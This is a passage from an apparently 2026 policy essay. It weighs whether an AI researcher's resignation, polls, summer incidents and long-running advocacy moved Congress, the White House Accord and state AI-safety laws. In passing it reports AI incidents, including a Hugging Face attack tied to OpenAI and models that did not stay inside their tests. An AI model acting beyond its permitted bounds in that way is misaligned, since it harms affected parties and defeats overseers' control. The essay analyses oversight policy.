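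Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and telling Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of recklessness, and could benefit a little if talk of superhuman AI raises the value of the whole industry. But profit is a poor explanation for his behaviour, because he would have done better financially to wait two months for the Anthropic shares.

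The idea that such warnings are marketing also explains Hubinger's reply poorly. A warning about AI usually says that the technology is powerful and addresses whether its makers can control it. The claim about power could attract investors, but admitting that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence gives customers a reason for caution and regulators a reason to act. A marketing department would be unlikely to suggest that admission weeks before a share sale. Some investors may care only about the power, but the company could appeal to them just as well by boasting about it without the admission.

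The criticism is stronger when it concerns what companies do with such statements. paddo quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and reports that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. A company can present itself as the responsible builder of a dangerous technology only if people think the technology is dangerous. Such a company can agree with a critic about the risk and present that agreement as a reason for customers and governments to trust it over its competitors.

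A company that believes its own warnings should support rules that burden it, and should sometimes delay a product because of those warnings. OpenAI's eleven-day pause is some evidence that it believes its warnings, though it had just had an incident and a repeat would have embarrassed it. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also called for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Yet OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to a super PAC that opposes rules of this kind. Outsiders can best judge OpenAI's sincerity by which bills it supports once those bills contain specific burdens.

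A warning can be true even if it helps a company's marketing. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary, and people check its claims against crime figures. For AI, they can check incident records and the results of outside tests, which is another reason the break-in mattered more than any statement about it.

### What the polls can show

If the resignation changed public opinion, people's answers to the same question should differ before and after it, but most of the published figures come from different questions.

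| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Should anyone develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable? | 64% said no |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

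(The questions are paraphrased.) The 64% in the first row and the 64% in the last don't show whether opinion stayed the same, because one question was about a prohibition and the other about the speed of development. The 73% doesn't show a rise either, because people can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, and the pollster supplied the word "survival".

The three results show that concern is broad. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that majorities of both parties held this view. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys that asked different questions and found the same balance in all of them, so one badly worded question is unlikely to have produced the result. These findings describe opinion in 2026, but they do not show whether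 any event that year changed it.

YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about the technology. The warnings may have increased worry, but the headline would also be accurate if worry had already been growing. To distinguish between these explanations, a pollster would have to show that worry rose faster just after the warnings.

Even with identical questions, a small change would be hard to detect. If two polls each question 1,000 people and about 64% give a certain answer, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points between them, so a warning that changed the minds of one adult in fifty would not show up. A daily survey with the same wording would do better, because researchers could compare the days just before 8 September with the days just after.

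Poll answers from before and after the end of September may not be comparable, even when the questions are worded identically. An executive order signed on the day of the Accord told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The order did not change the legal definition. But someone who has heard officials use the term for ordinary software may answer a question about banning superintelligence differently than they would have in August, without having changed their mind.

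None of these polls measures salience. One survey that does asks people to name the country's most important problem. When the AI Futures Project checked it in 2026, it had shown no increase in people naming AI.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, gave a different impression when he told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues, "if not the top issue", for voters in his district (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). People who talk to their congressman are not a random sample, and Foster was arguing for a new committee on AI at the time. Still, a lawmaker's beliefs about voters can influence him or her even if they are inaccurate. If many members of Congress shared Foster's impression, public attention could have affected policy before it appeared in any survey.

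### What moved Congress

The first argument in the resignation's favor is that politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, had said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI. None of the earlier resignations had produced a similar response.

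The best single piece of evidence appeared on 10 September. People with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports, from their account, that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, and statements of this kind are rare.

But the sources were anonymous, and they spoke only two days after Coxon's first post. They also said the senators could introduce the bill the following week. Senators from two parties rarely agree on the text of a technical bill that fast, so they may already have had a draft or at least a set of ideas. In that case, the resignation may have given them a reason to hurry. The bill was supposed to be the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections, but no such law passed. The resignation therefore deserves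 some credit for a negotiation, which is the sixth link in the chain, but it did not lead to a rule.

The summer's incidents have a longer record of official responses. Republican senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and sent the company 16 questions about it. Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal also demanded answers. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. These actions were explicitly about the attack and would make sense even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

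The White House had also outlined a testing scheme in August, before the resignation. Developers could voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release, and officials would test the models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. According to Techdirt, the government would not say more about its criteria or which models it would cover. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish the details. This scheme is a more obvious forerunner of the Accord than anything in Coxon's posts, which don't ask for voluntary testing.

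The strongest argument for the importance of the incidents is that they helped to cause the resignation. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that used the resignation to press its own case, notes in its statement *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that Coxon had cited the incidents as a warning of what could follow. If the models had stayed inside their tests, he might not have quit in September, and if he had, fewer people would have believed him.

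The years of work that preceded both also mattered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped place people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing scheduled for 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra due to speak. Hinton had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, Tegmark's institute had organised the pause letter, and Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Without that earlier work, senators who became alarmed in September would have had fewer experts to call and fewer proposals to consider.

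The weakness of this case is that the same decade of work had not persuaded the public. In research reported that April, the Seismic Foundation found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI. This is evidence that the donors had not created public demand, but they had mostly addressed elites and could still have prepared specialists for a moment like this. In Kingdon's terms, they had worked on proposals and prepared the people who would present them, and the incidents and Coxon then drew attention to the problem.

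Nobody can divide the credit neatly, because the effect of each cause depended on the other. In an invented example, the chance that senators negotiate a serious bill is 10% with neither the incidents nor the resignation, 30% with only the incidents, 15% with only the resignation, and 60% with both. The resignation then adds 30 percentage points to the chance with the incidents alone, and the incidents add 45 to the chance with the resignation alone. Coxon's supporters and people who credit the incidents could each state their contribution correctly and together claim 75 points, although the chance rose by only 50.

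It is also unclear how replaceable Coxon was. Almost immediately afterwards, Daniel Kokotajlo gave another stark warning on Joe Rogan's podcast, in an appearance he had presumably arranged earlier. Robinson left OpenAI within about a month. In a year with serious incidents and many worried employees, some insider would probably have attracted wide attention by the end of autumn. If so, Coxon mainly brought the surge forward by a few weeks. That could still have mattered, because Congress was about to break for the elections.

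### What changed in policy

The most definite federal result so far is a set of deadlines for putting the September Accord into practice. On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

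These commitments are more specific than most voluntary promises, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to check whether the auditor can see what it needs and publish what it finds. The redactions in METR's October review of Anthropic show why those terms matter. A company that misses the deadline would also not be breaking the law. The Accord still lets the companies decide whether to build more powerful systems, which Coxon had objected to.

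Bills in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of developers.

| Proposal | Main differences |
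|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

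The power to limit the growth of capabilities resembles the tools for "deliberately pacing" development that the 1,100 employees had asked for in July. It is also closer to Coxon's complaint about racing than anything in the Accord is. But the resemblance doesn't show where the drafters got the idea, and campaigners had been proposing similar powers since the pause letter.

The proposal from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence most directly addresses the fear of extinction. It had not become law by early December either. Congress would have to go much further to pass a ban than to require testing. The ban's supporters would also still have to define superintelligence and explain the definition to voters, even though the administration has decided to call all AI "Super Intelligence."

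States moved earlier and passed binding laws. Within days of the resignation, LaCasse reported that California's governor had recently signed a bill under which independent organisations will assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. The legislature had already passed both, so Coxon can hardly have prompted them. Their deadlines are 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029. Neither contains the "kill switch" requirement from the vetoed SB 1047. After Coxon resigned, Congressman Ted Lieu called for that requirement again, this time in federal law.

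A delay before a law takes effect could matter as much as its content. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period and become 32 times as long. Where a model can now complete 27-hour tasks half the time, its successors could do the same with tasks of about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The trend may well slow, but lawmakers writing tests for today's systems would have to plan for much more capable ones by the time inspections began.
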